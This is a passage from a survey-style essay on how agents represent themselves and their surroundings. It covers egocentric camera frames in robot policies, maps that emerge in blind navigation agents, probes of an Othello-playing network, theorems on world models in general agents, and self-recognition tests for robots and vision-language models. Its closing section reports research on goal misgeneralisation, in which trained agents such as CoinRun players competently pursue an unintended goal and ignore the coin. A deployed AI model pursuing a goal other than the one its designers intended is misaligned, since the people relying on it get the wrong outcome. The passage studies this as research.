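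In table football the agent controls eleven figures at once, so it has no single "here". The researchers used the ball as the anchor, which made the input functional rather than agent-centred. The agent did very well with this input, conceding 73 goals in 50,000 against the same network with absolute coordinates, and 330 against a simpler network that had made better use of those coordinates.

Some robots now choose the origin of their coordinates. *Hierarchical Equivariant Policy via Frame Transfer* (2025) describes a policy with two levels. The upper level picks a place in the scene, and the lower level works out the detailed movement in coordinates centred on that place. When the lower level was given the place as an extra input instead of as the origin, mean success over six tasks fell from 94 to 78 per cent. In the full system, a learned policy moves the origin as the task goes on. This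 origin is close to one of Agre's entities, something like the-place-where-I-am-about-to-work.

The same choice arises for a robot's actions. A policy can output a position for the gripper in the fixed frame of the robot's base, or a movement relative to where the gripper is now. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) points out that a policy that uses the fixed frame has to learn from data that the same movement works in different places. OpenVLA and π0, two well-known models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, used relative movements for part of their training. The method in *Pix2Act* (2026) predicts movements within the camera images and succeeded in 69 per cent of unseen tests. Predicting actions in three-dimensional space instead lowered the success rate by about 28 percentage points with absolute positions, but by only 14 with movements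 relative to the gripper.

### Recent robots with more than one camera

Hsu and colleagues advised using the hand camera alone when its view is sufficient, and otherwise adding a fixed camera with care. Duan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views*, tested something similar on a real two-armed robot. They used the same pretrained policy and varied only the cameras. The robot sorted objects, nested baskets and put plates in a rack, with ten trials of each task per camera arrangement. Half of its score was for progress and half for finishing quickly and cleanly.

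With wide-angle cameras on both wrists, the robot scored 70.4 on average. Adding the full image from a fixed head-height camera lowered the score to 64.7. This drop resembles the harm that Hsu and colleagues had found, although the robot completed more of the tasks with the extra camera, 73 per cent against 63. It lost points because it was slower or needed more attempts. Cropping the extra image to the work area raised the average score to 79.5, so irrelevant background caused at least part of the drop.

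The fixed camera should matter more when the wrist cameras have a narrower view. With a narrow wrist view, the cropped image raised the average score from 39.2 to 57.9. At two intermediate widths, which Duan and colleagues tested only on the baskets, it lowered the score by 5.3 and 7.9 points. One more or one fewer clean finish in ten trials changes the score by 5 points, so these two results are weak evidence of harm.

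*BeyondEgo* (2026) gives a clearer case for an outside view. A humanoid robot that learned only from its own camera succeeded in 48 per cent of trials, and in 23.5 per cent when the scene changed. With a method that also learned from an outside camera, success rose to 92 per cent, and to 65 per cent when the scene changed. Simpler ways of combining the two views reached 49.5 and 55 per cent in the changed scenes, so much of the gain came from the outside view itself and some from how the robot used it. This is consistent with the earlier hand-camera results, which favoured the agent's own view only where it showed enough, but it is evidence against a general rule that agent-centred views cope better with change.

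Adding a second agent-centred view can make a policy less robust. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) trained a policy on video from head cameras, then added wrist cameras in the last stage of training on the robot. Success fell only slightly in familiar conditions, but the policy lost much of its ability to handle unfamiliar ones. An intermediate stage of training on human videos that included wrist views largely restored this ability. In one set of unfamiliar scenes, success was then 61.2 per cent with the wrist views and 62.0 per cent without them. Hsu and colleagues had attributed a similar loss to the fixed viewpoint, but the timing of a new view evidently matters as well.

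A policy that uses a hand camera also depends on where the camera is mounted on the hand. *WARP-VLA* (2026) reports that policies did substantially worse when the researchers moved the wrist camera to a new angle. The mount is an unarticulated constituent of everything such a policy learns about "ahead" and "near". Policies that use fixed cameras also depend on the camera's position, but the surroundings can mask this. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) notes that a policy can infer the camera's position relative to the robot from the table and floor, as long as the robot always stands in the same place on them. The paper therefore includes tests in which the table and the robot's place on it vary at random, much as Ye and colleagues had replaced the figure that revealed the map's direction.

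Konidaris and Barto found that agents did best with both kinds of description. *Dense Reward for Multi-View 3D Reasoning with Global Maps and Local Views* (2026) reports a similar result for a small vision-language model that answers questions about space. Given maps of scenes but no further training, the model scored 41.4 with a world-centred map, 45.5 with an agent-centred one and 52.2 with both. The model received both maps ready-made, whereas an agent that sees only from where it stands has to build any world-centred map itself.

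## Navigation agents that learn maps they were not given

A neural network trained by reward may form a map that nobody designed, unlike Toto's map, which was built by hand. Training shapes the network's memory to keep whatever helps it get more reward, so a designer who leaves out a world model can't assume that the trained agent will lack one.

### Crossing a house blind

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, looked for such maps in agents that could perceive almost nothing. Each agent was a simulated cylinder, 20 centimetres wide and 1.5 metres tall, in a digital copy of a real building. It received the goal's position relative to its starting point and, at each step, its own position and heading relative to that same point. It had no camera or collision sensor. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left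 or right, or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

The agent's policy was a standard recurrent network. Its memory consisted of 3,072 numbers, none of them set aside for a map. Wijmans and colleagues trained it in 483 buildings for about two billion steps, then tested it in 18 others. The main reward was for getting closer to the goal, measured along the shortest walkable route. The simulator needed a map of each building to calculate this reward, but the agent never received one. It got no reward during the tests.

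| | Trials that reached the goal | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Wall-following rule with hints | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

Path efficiency compares the shortest route with the one taken, and failed trials count as zero. Under the wall-following rule, the agent heads straight for the goal and, when it meets an obstacle, follows the wall until it gets round. The hints told the agent whether going left or right would be better.

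The blind agents also spent most of their time near walls, although the reward favoured quick routes. They could find an obstacle only by running into it, and every test building was new to them. To test whether this explained the wall-following, Wijmans and colleagues trained other agents in a single building each, with coordinates that stayed the same from trial to trial. These agents learned nearly perfect routes and did not follow walls, but they never reached the goal in a new building.

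### Inheriting another agent's memory

To test how much the blind agents relied on memory, the researchers limited the network to its most recent observations. With only the latest observation, the agents almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until the window reached about 1,000 steps, over which an agent travels 89 metres on average. This test could exaggerate the need for memory, since the network had not trained with a window. Agents trained with a window did better, but even those with 256 steps, the longest window the researchers could practically train, performed worse than agents with unlimited memory.

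They then tested what the memory contained. After an agent reached its goal, they copied its memory into a second blind agent of the same design, which had to make the same trip from the original starting point. They trained the second agent separately, so it did not influence what the first one stored. In new buildings, the second agent's path efficiency was 85.0 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first.

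That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the memory, because the second agent attempted only the trips on which the first had succeeded. Without its failed trips, the first agent's figure would rise to about 66. A fairer comparison is with second agents that started with either an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had led along the same path. Agents that inherited the first agent's memory beat both by 13 percentage points in efficiency and 4 in success. Since the untrained network's memory was no better than an empty one, the first agent must have learned what to store.

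Part of the gain came from leaving out detours. In a sample of 216 trips by first agents, 62 per cent included at least one loop, and the loops averaged about eight metres. A second agent could avoid these without a map if it inherited a list of places with the loops removed. Indeed, when the researchers tried to decode where an agent had been earlier in a trip, they made larger errors for places on a detour, which suggests that the agent's memory retained less information about those places.

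A list of places explains two other results less well. The memory was about as useful for going from the goal back to the start as for going from the start to the goal. Second agents also crossed floor the first had never touched, for example by cutting diagonally across a room. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 32 centimetres from the nearest point on the first one's path, and 55 centimetres on return trips. These distances are only one or two forward steps, so the shortcuts were mostly small, but they required some information about space the first agent had not visited.

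### What a decoding probe can show

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory. A model trained to read facts from a network's internal state is called a *probe*. They measured each plan's overlap with the building by dividing the area that is open floor in both by the area that is open floor in either. The average overlap was 32.5 per cent with a trained agent's memory and 12.5 per cent with an untrained agent's.

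When a probe works on new cases, the internal state contains information about the fact in question, but the probe may also supply some of the answer. If an agent had walked along one wall, the floor-plan probe often predicted a second, parallel wall that the agent had not touched, as in a corridor. It could do this because it had trained on many buildings. The researchers accepted that the agent's memory was necessary for these predictions but not sufficient. A simpler probe can add less information of its own. One that only took a weighted sum of the numbers in memory detected whether the agent had just hit something with 98 per cent accuracy, and ten of the 3,072 numbers were enough for 96 per cent.

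An agent's memory can also contain information that the agent has not learned to keep. For agents with a depth camera, an untrained network's memory gave slightly better floor plans than a trained one's, with an overlap of 42.9 per cent against 40.1. The trained memory did better on a measure that gave equal weight to open and blocked areas. The camera's images contain so much about the layout that even random connections pass some of it on. Sighted agents may still keep a sparser map, such as a record of which places connect to which, that a probe for floor plans would miss. But these mixed results are compatible with Brooks's view that an agent that can look at the world has less need to store it.

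Most importantly, a probe can find information that the agent does not use. The limited-window test shows that the blind agents depended on old observations, but not that they depended on a floor plan. The inheritance test shows that a second agent can learn to use the layout in the first agent's memory, but not that the first agent used it. A more direct test is to change the stored information and see whether the behaviour changes to match, as researchers have done with a network that predicts Othello moves.

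### "Mine" and "yours"

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a language model trained on lists of legal moves, such as A4, to predict which moves could come next. It received no board and no rules. Probes that were themselves small neural networks could still recover the colour of each square from the model's internal state, though probes that took weighted sums did poorly.

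Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the simple probes had been trained to detect the wrong distinction.

| Type of probe | What it had to distinguish | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Small neural network | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Weighted sum | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

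Always guessing the most common colour for each square at that stage of the game would score 61.8 per cent, so the first probe had learned little. "Mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. A small neural network can work out a disc's colour by combining whose turn it is with whether the disc is "mine" or "yours", but a weighted sum of the two cannot.

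Nanda and colleagues then edited the internal state, pushing it from "yours" towards "mine" for a chosen square, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc instead, the average was 0.02. The network therefore used this information to predict moves.

The Othello network's internal board is a world model, because one can work out the layout of the game from it. It is also indexical, because a disc that nobody touches switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn. The network shows that the layout of a world can be stored partly in indexical terms, although Agre had defined world models as objective. The squares in its model keep fixed identities, while the colours depend on whose turn it is. This allows a kind of passive transfer between the players.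 A legal move traps some of "yours" between two of "mine", so whatever the network learns about Black's moves also applies to White's. The network does not play for either side, however, and "mine" refers to each player in turn.

The internal board explains only part of how the network works. From about the middle of the game, the network often arrived at the right moves before the stage of processing where probes could read the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in this half of the game, which suggests that the network uses both methods. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found the board layout in seven different language models, so the original result was not limited to one network.

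Like the blind navigator, the Othello model cannot see its surroundings, so any information it uses about them has to come from memory. Pengi, by contrast, had the whole board in view on every cycle.

### A theorem about general agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent of any design contains a model of its environment if it can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals. They present this as an answer to Brooks, who had proposed that agents did not need one.

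The agents in the theorem receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
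- The agent can observe the state completely, and does not choose at random.
- For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

The model consists of an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each probability $P$ that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can calculate these estimates, with an error of at most

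$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals of depth 201, the estimate is within 0.05 of the truth. If the agent's chance of success is only half the best possible, the estimate is within about 0.07. For a rare outcome with a probability of 0.01, the perfect agent's error bound is about 0.01, as large as the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very capable and still know little about rare events.

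The method offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70 per cent of the time, and the door closes again after each push. The robot must first turn left or right, then push the door ten times. If it turns left, it succeeds only if the door opens at most $r$ times, and if it turns right, only if the door opens more than $r$ times.

When $r$ is 6, the door has a 65 per cent chance of opening more than six times, so a perfect agent turns right. When $r$ is 7, it has a 62 per cent chance of opening at most seven times, so the agent turns left. Someone who sees the agent switch at 7 can work out that each push succeeds with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow the range, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome would recover the whole model. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which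 makes the estimate less precise.

Richens and colleagues tested this method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the third assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became good at deeper goals.

### One step ahead

The theorem does not cover agents whose goals concern only the very next state. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect behaviour on such goals puts no useful bounds on the probabilities. The agent has to pick the action most likely to work, but it doesn't need to estimate how likely that is. If pushing is the most likely way to open the door in one step, the agent should push, whether this works 70 per cent of the time or 30.

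Pengi does not fall under this exception, even though its gates choose every command from present conditions. The exception depends on how far ahead an agent's goals lie, and an agent can achieve distant goals without looking ahead while it runs. Pengi's two-ice-cube trick kills a bee several moves after the first kick, although nothing in the circuit represents the later moves, so by this standard Pengi is not a one-step agent.

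The theorem fails to apply to Pengi for the simpler reason that Pengi accepts no goals, so an observer cannot offer it a bet on what an ice cube will do and see which side it takes. The observer could still infer a little about the rules from Pengi's behaviour, such as that a sliding cube stops when it hits another, but far less than the theorem's agents must contain. Sonja takes instructions, but not the wide range of goals the theorem requires.

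The theorem does not cover the blind navigators either, so their maps are a separate discovery. Each of their goals is to reach a single place, so its depth is one, and the theorem gives no useful bound at that depth. The navigators also cannot observe the building.

### Agents that cannot see everything

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn when it sees only part of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such environments and to agents that choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The result holds even when every state looks the same to the agent.

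The goals in the proof have no time limit, so after making its bet the agent can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough. It needs to know the odds when it bets, but it never needs to know where it is. Cifuentes points out that an agent can achieve such a goal without being able to tell that it has. The goals refer to the true state of the world. If they referred only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent would not have to know the underlying world at all. This distinction matters for deictic systems because their designers usually describe success in terms of what the agent can register.

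*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses perceptual aliasing more directly. Suppose a robot is equally often in either of two corridors that look alike, and has to bet on whether it will find the door there open. The door is open nine times out of ten in one corridor and one time out of ten in the other. If the robot remembers how it got there, it can win 90 per cent of its bets. If its memory is the same in both corridors, it can win only 50 per cent, which is 44 per cent less than the best possible. Nayebi proved more generally that an agent that does well on average must distinguish in its memory between any histories that often call for opposite, confident predictions.

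The requirement covers only distinctions that the agent's tasks test. In Nayebi's example of an either-or bet, even perfect choices show only whether an outcome is more likely than not. Recovering the probability requires a series of bets at different odds.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to assuming that an agent is competent at every goal. They prove that an agent that is less than optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. Richens and colleagues had noted that their own proof needs only a small set of goals, so this result does not overturn their theorem, but it limits how much of a real agent's knowledge anyone should expect to recover. Lu and colleagues test one transition at a time. If an agent does well on the goals relevant to a transition, its behaviour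 implies an accurate estimate of that transition. For other transitions, a model inferred from its behaviour can be badly wrong without affecting the tasks the agent is good at.

### Recoverable from behaviour, or used

The theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that an observer could reconstruct an agent's model from the agent's choices. They note that it does not show how the agent uses the model, or whether it plans with it. They criticise the good regulator theorem of 1970 for counting any fixed policy as a model of the system it controls, even one that always takes the same action. Their own standard is much stricter, because the recovered model has to predict what the environment will do.

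Still, a list of answers could meet that demand. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 bets for each, the method needs 100,000 choices from the agent. A program could store all of these in a table, and an observer would recover the same probabilities from it as from an agent that calculated each choice. The proof does not rule out such a table, though one can argue that it is unrealistic for an agent that handles every possible goal, since the number of goals grows enormously with depth. No single entry in the table would represent how often the door sticks.

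The two designs can be told apart by their behaviour only if the environment changes, for example if somebody oils the door. An agent that stored the door's probability once would then need only one correction, whereas the table would need one for every bet about the door, much as Agre's friend had to learn the water cooler's new location twice.

Probes may find a model even in an agent that plans too badly to satisfy the theorem, but they require access to the agent's internal state and a guess about what to look for. Nanda and colleagues' edits to the Othello network come closest to testing for a single stored fact, because changing one square altered the predictions for all the moves that depended on it. Wijmans and colleagues copied their agents' memories whole and did not try editing a single fact in one, such as the position of a wall.

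## Finding oneself on the screen: what a missing self-model costs

Wijmans and colleagues' blind navigators received their own position at every step, so they never had to work out where they were. Most of the other systems had similar help. A robot with a camera on its body can avoid a wall without representing itself, because "ahead" always means ahead of the same camera. Derstroff and colleagues told their program which figure in each Atari game was the player's before it subtracted that figure's position from those of the others. Pengi put marker 0 on the only penguin. If the agent is always the same thing, a designer can specify which thing it is in advance, or leave that implicit in how the sensors and motors are connected. A self-model starts to matter when the agent could be any of several things in view.

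### Several candidates on one screen

In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), De Freitas and colleagues built several simple video games in which people and learning programs had to identify themselves among a set of candidates to play well. They started from the proposal that a self, in computational terms, is a representation of one's body at a particular time and place, together with the recognition that this body is the agent. Pengi's marker 0 supplies only the representation of the body.

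The 124 people who played were nearly optimal at finding themselves on the screen, while well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms that can master much more complex video games were far from optimal.

It is easy to see why a good player needs so few moves. Suppose there are four identical figures on the screen. One obeys the player, and each of the other three moves up, down, left or right at random whenever the player presses a key. A particular impostor matches $n$ presses in a row with probability $4^{-n}$, so the chance that $n$ presses rule out all three is

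$$(1-4^{-n})^3.$$

This is 42 per cent after one press, 82 per cent after two and 95 per cent after three.

To find itself on the screen, the player has to remember what it pressed and where the figures were. A policy that responds only to the current screen faces perceptual aliasing, because the screen looks the same whichever of the four figures it controls. If the goal is in the middle with one figure on each side, each figure would have to move in a different direction to reach it, so the policy's first move will be right only a quarter of the time.

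Besides memory, the agent needs to learn to use its first moves to test which figure it controls. It has no reason to learn this in ordinary video games, because the joystick controls the same figure in every game and the agent can learn the right responses to that figure's appearance. If control passed to another figure partway through, an agent would have to notice that its commands no longer had the usual effect, and test again. An agent that had learned to identify itself only at the start would keep steering by a figure it no longer controlled. Either a lack of memory or a lack of practice at such tests could produce a gap like the one De Freitas and colleagues found.

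They suggest that self-orienting lets people cope flexibly with new settings. Paul, Ullman and colleagues (2023), who also used self-orientation games, extend the idea to thinking in general. On their account, someone facing an unexpected problem first has to work out which environments they could be in and where they are in the relevant one before they can frame the problem from that position.

### Language models in unfamiliar games

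The closest later tests use other games, in which finding oneself is one of several things to discover. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on twelve small grid games that 32 people had learned in a brain scanner. The people saw coloured squares, while the models received a text listing each object's colour and position. Neither group was told what the colours stood for. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 discovered through its actions which object it controlled.

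| Player | What it brought to the games | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| People | Everyday knowledge | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, the best language model | General knowledge from text, and hints about grid games | 65% |
| EMPA, a program that infers rules and plans with them | A hand-coded list of the kinds of rule such games can have | 64% |
| Double DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm | Nothing, but it trained on each level separately | 28% |
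| Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest language model | The same kind as DeepSeek V3.2 | 11% |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because people had 60 seconds for each level and the models had a limited number of steps. They also cover the whole game, so a player could find itself immediately and still fail to work out the goal. But the language models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while the deep reinforcement learning agents needed orders of magnitude more. A model that starts with the assumption that one of the objects is probably "me" only has to identify which one.

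The models did worse after their first win on a level. People took a median of 32 steps for each further win, and the models took between 45 and 88. Botos and colleagues attribute this mainly to models that repeated their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one. On levels with random elements, some of the smaller models also failed to react when other characters were in new positions. Pengi could not make this mistake because it keeps no record of a route to replay.

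The games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) come with no instructions or stated objective. Each is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and people can complete all of them. According to *Twin* (2026), a strong model scored 7.8 per cent when it played directly and 61.1 per cent with off-the-shelf software that let it work by writing code. *Twin* builds on this with a coding agent that writes a model of the game as a program while it plays, and checks the program against the result of every move. The agent cannot check its guesses about the goal this way, so it writes down competing guesses and explores.

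A program of this kind has to specify which cells each command moves, which is a limited form of self-model. This also provides a check that Pengi lacked. If control passed to another figure, the result of the next command would contradict the program's prediction, and the agent could correct the one line responsible. But the agent has to write and test a new program for every game.

### Acting without a map position

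A designer can also include the self in the agent's representations from the start. In *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action* (1995), Lespérance and Levesque develop a logic for describing what a robot has to know to act. They argue that this knowledge is usually indexical. If a robot knows where an object is relative to itself, it can generally go and pick the object up, even if it doesn't know the object's position on a map. They had also pointed out in an earlier paper, *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans* (1990), that the robot need not know which particular object it is.

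Suppose a cup is $f$ metres ahead of a robot and $l$ metres to its left. If the robot is at map position $a$ and its heading is $\theta$, measured anticlockwise from east, the cup's map position is

$$p = a + f(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta) + l(-\sin\theta,\ \cos\theta).$$

A cup is three metres ahead and one metre to the left of a robot at (4, 2). The cup is at (3, 5) if the robot is facing north and at (7, 3) if it is facing east. A robot that cannot tell north from east can still fetch the cup, because the same movements work in both cases.

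Like Rosenschein's theory, logics of knowledge generally define what an agent knows as what is true in every situation it could be in. To cover indexical knowledge, each situation has to include the agent's own position and heading as well as the layout of the world. A robot can then know that a cup is three metres ahead, because this is true in every situation it could be in, without knowing the cup's map position, which differs between those situations.

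The equation also shows when the robot does need to know its own position. If somebody asks it to fetch whatever is at (3, 5), it cannot work out $f$ and $l$ without $a$ and $\theta$. John Perry's lost hiker has the same problem, because a good map is no use to someone who cannot tell which point on it is "here". The 1990 paper uses navigation by map to show the value of having both kinds of knowledge in one logic. A self-model of this sort lets a robot use information that people have recorded in map terms, but it must keep track of its position as it moves, which was a good part of the work in Toto.

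### Cassie's three registers

*Embodied Cassie* (Shapiro, 1998) describes Cassie, a reasoning program that controlled a wheeled robot in a NASA project. Cassie stored its beliefs as logical statements and took commands in simple English. Its world was a room containing two people (Stu and Bill), a green robot and three identical red robots. In the real room, coloured cubes and balls stood in for all of them.

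Cassie had three registers for indexical words:

- I held the program's symbol for Cassie itself, B1.
- YOU held the symbol for whoever Cassie was talking to.
- NOW held the symbol for the current time.

The program used the registers to translate between conversation and its stored statements. When Bill said "I", it looked up YOU and found B5, its symbol for Bill. When Bill said "you", it looked up I and found B1. "Come here" meant coming to wherever the person in YOU was. The program called Bill "you" when replying to him and "Bill" when replying to Stu, but the statement behind the reply contained B5 in both cases. So the program gave Cassie and everyone else permanent names internally, as in objective representation.

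This let Cassie represent someone it was no longer talking to, which Pengi's design does not allow. After Cassie had switched from talking to Stu to talking to Bill, Bill asked who it had talked to, and it answered that it had talked to Stu and was talking to "you". An agent with only the entity the-person-I-am-talking-to could respond properly to each man in turn, but it would have no way to represent the previous one after the switch.

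The program used the NOW register to determine tense. Whenever Cassie acted, the function that carried out the action created new time symbols, recorded their order, and updated NOW. Cassie could keep talking while the robot went somewhere, but stopped looking at Stu when it looked at Bill. The statement about looking at Stu kept its old time symbol, so the program reported it in the past tense.

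### Do the registers answer Agre?

Ten years earlier, Agre had rejected simply adding a constant "I" to logic. "Expressive power is over-rated," he wrote, and asked instead for a description of the causal relationships that let an agent keep track of objects.

Cassie's registers meet this objection to different degrees. NOW meets it best, because Cassie's actions advance it, and Shapiro explains in detail how. YOU changes when Cassie carries out a command to talk to somebody else. This keeps it correct as long as only the person Cassie is talking to speaks. If Bill walked up during a conversation with Stu and said "Come here", the robot would presumably go to Stu.

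The I register never changes. It refers to the right robot only because the program's commands go to that robot's motors, and no symbol in the program represents that connection. Shapiro's group could run the same reasoning code on four different simulations and on the real robot, with B1 in the register each time.

Cassie did not have to infer what it was doing, because the function that performed an action also stored a statement that Cassie was doing it or had done it. Shapiro calls this first-person privileged knowledge, and argues that it counts as knowledge because the act produces the belief. The design assumed that an action was over when its function finished, which was true in the simpler simulations. On the real robot, the function only started the action, so Cassie would say "I went to Bill" while the robot was probably still crossing the floor. When somebody told it to go to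 the green robot and then to Bill, the functions ran so fast that the robot seemed to skip the green robot and go straight to Bill.

In these cases "I" referred to the right robot and "Bill" to the right cube, but the sentence was still false. The reasoning program was missing a signal from the wheels, and Shapiro concluded that it needed feedback all the way from the lowest level. This supports Agre's point that the work is in maintaining the connection. The registers were still useful, since Cassie could not have kept track of its conversations without something like them.

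*Now*, a later paper on indexical reasoning in the logical tradition, comes close to Agre's view. It accepts Perry's argument that rational action requires indexicality, but proposes building indexicality into the interaction between reasoning and acting rather than into the language of an agent's beliefs.

### Recognising a reflection

A body-mounted camera fixes what "ahead" means, but it may not show the agent its own body. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models could use a mirror to make up for this. Each model controlled a simulated body that it could not see directly, in a room with coloured cubes and an unlabelled mirror. It had to go to the cube that matched its body's colour. The table gives the percentage of successful trials for six of the eight models, all of which were available by spring 2026. When the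 mirror was partly blocked, the model only had to name its body's colour.

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | Mirror and a false statement about its colour | Mirror and other agents | Partly blocked mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 | 52 | 14 | 67 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71 | 14 | 43 | 67 | 14 |
| Gemma4 26B | 57 | 10 | 29 | 19 | 5 |
| GPT 5.1 | 52 | 19 | 52 | 38 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 38 | 38 | 71 | 19 |
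| Ministral 3 14B | 10 | 0 | 24 | 33 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest with a clear mirror, but it also chose the right cube in about half the trials without one, when it had no visual evidence of its own colour. Ziliotto and colleagues attribute such successes to guessing or shortcuts. Adding the mirror raised Qwen 3.6 Plus's score by 57 points and Claude's by 38.

The models seldom failed because they couldn't find the mirror. Gemma4 26B had the mirror in view in every trial of the basic task but failed more than 40 per cent of them. Claude also saw it in every trial with the false statement, but its success rate fell to 14 per cent.

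The trials with other agents come closest to the self-finding games. Between one and six other bodies could appear both directly and in the mirror, and the model was supposed to pick out the reflection that moved when it did. However, some of these bodies could be the same colour as the model's own. A model that mistook one of them for itself would still go to the right cube, so success is weaker evidence of self-recognition than it seems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the other bodies present. Judging by the size of the reported errors, there were probably only about 20 trials per condition, so the improvement could be chance.

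The models' remarks about themselves were a poor guide to what they had seen. Even without a mirror, Claude named a colour for its own body in every trial. Agre's objection to the constant "I" also applies to these models, although they don't express their statements in logic. A model can produce a well-formed statement about "my body" without anything connecting it to the body the model controls.

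### Robots that learn their own shape

A robot can establish that connection by moving and comparing the result with what it predicted. In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006) built a four-legged robot that started without a model of how its parts fitted together. It inferred one from how its motor commands affected its sensors, and used it to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised the model and found a different gait.

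The four-legged robot could therefore adjust by itself to a change in its body that would have meant rewiring Brooks's Genghis. To do this it needed test movements and computation that Genghis could do without as long as its body did not change.

A robot that learns its shape from a camera has a further problem if other bodies are in view. It seems to need a model of its body to identify itself, and to need to identify itself before it can learn the model. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) shows that a robot can identify itself without knowing in advance what it looks like. It uses proprioception, an internal sense of how its joints are moving, to pick out the body whose appearance changes in agreement with those movements. It then learns a three-dimensional self-model from images of that body, without being given a description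 of its joints and limbs. Infants seem to develop in the same order, distinguishing themselves from others well before they have a detailed representation of their bodies.

The method works only if the other bodies move differently from the robot. If several humanoids performed the same routine in step, all their movements would match what the robot senses from its joints. The robot would have to move out of step to find itself, much as a player in a self-finding game presses a key to see which character moves. The self-model also covers only geometry, since it maps joint positions to the space the body fills. A robot could use it to predict whether its arm would hit a table, but not whether lifting a heavy box would pull it over.

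## Trained agents moved to changed settings

Moving the water cooler revealed where Agre's friend had really been going. Researchers have since deliberately changed the surroundings of trained agents in similar ways. Some agents stop behaving sensibly. Others remain competent but pursue a different goal from the one their designers meant the reward to teach. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

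Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in several video games. By their definition, an agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that it could do the task well after a little more training. They do not require the agent to represent the goal it pursues.

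People can disagree about whether behaviour looks goal-directed, so Langosco and colleagues also propose a calculation. It compares two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first sum averages over the rewards $R$ that an agent might be pursuing. The second averages over simple devices $d$, which are fixed rules for responding to whatever is directly ahead. The weights $\eta$ are the prior plausibility of each reward or device. If the first sum is larger, the path looks more like the pursuit of a goal.

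They tested the calculation on paths they had constructed in a 20 by 20 grid. It gave a probability of more than 99.9 per cent that an agent had produced the paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and about 7 per cent for paths that wandered at random unless they crossed a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger settings, so in the video games the researchers looked for a plausible description of what the agent was pursuing and sometimes tested it against a rival one.

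### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, the player's character runs through a level full of monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the monsters and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

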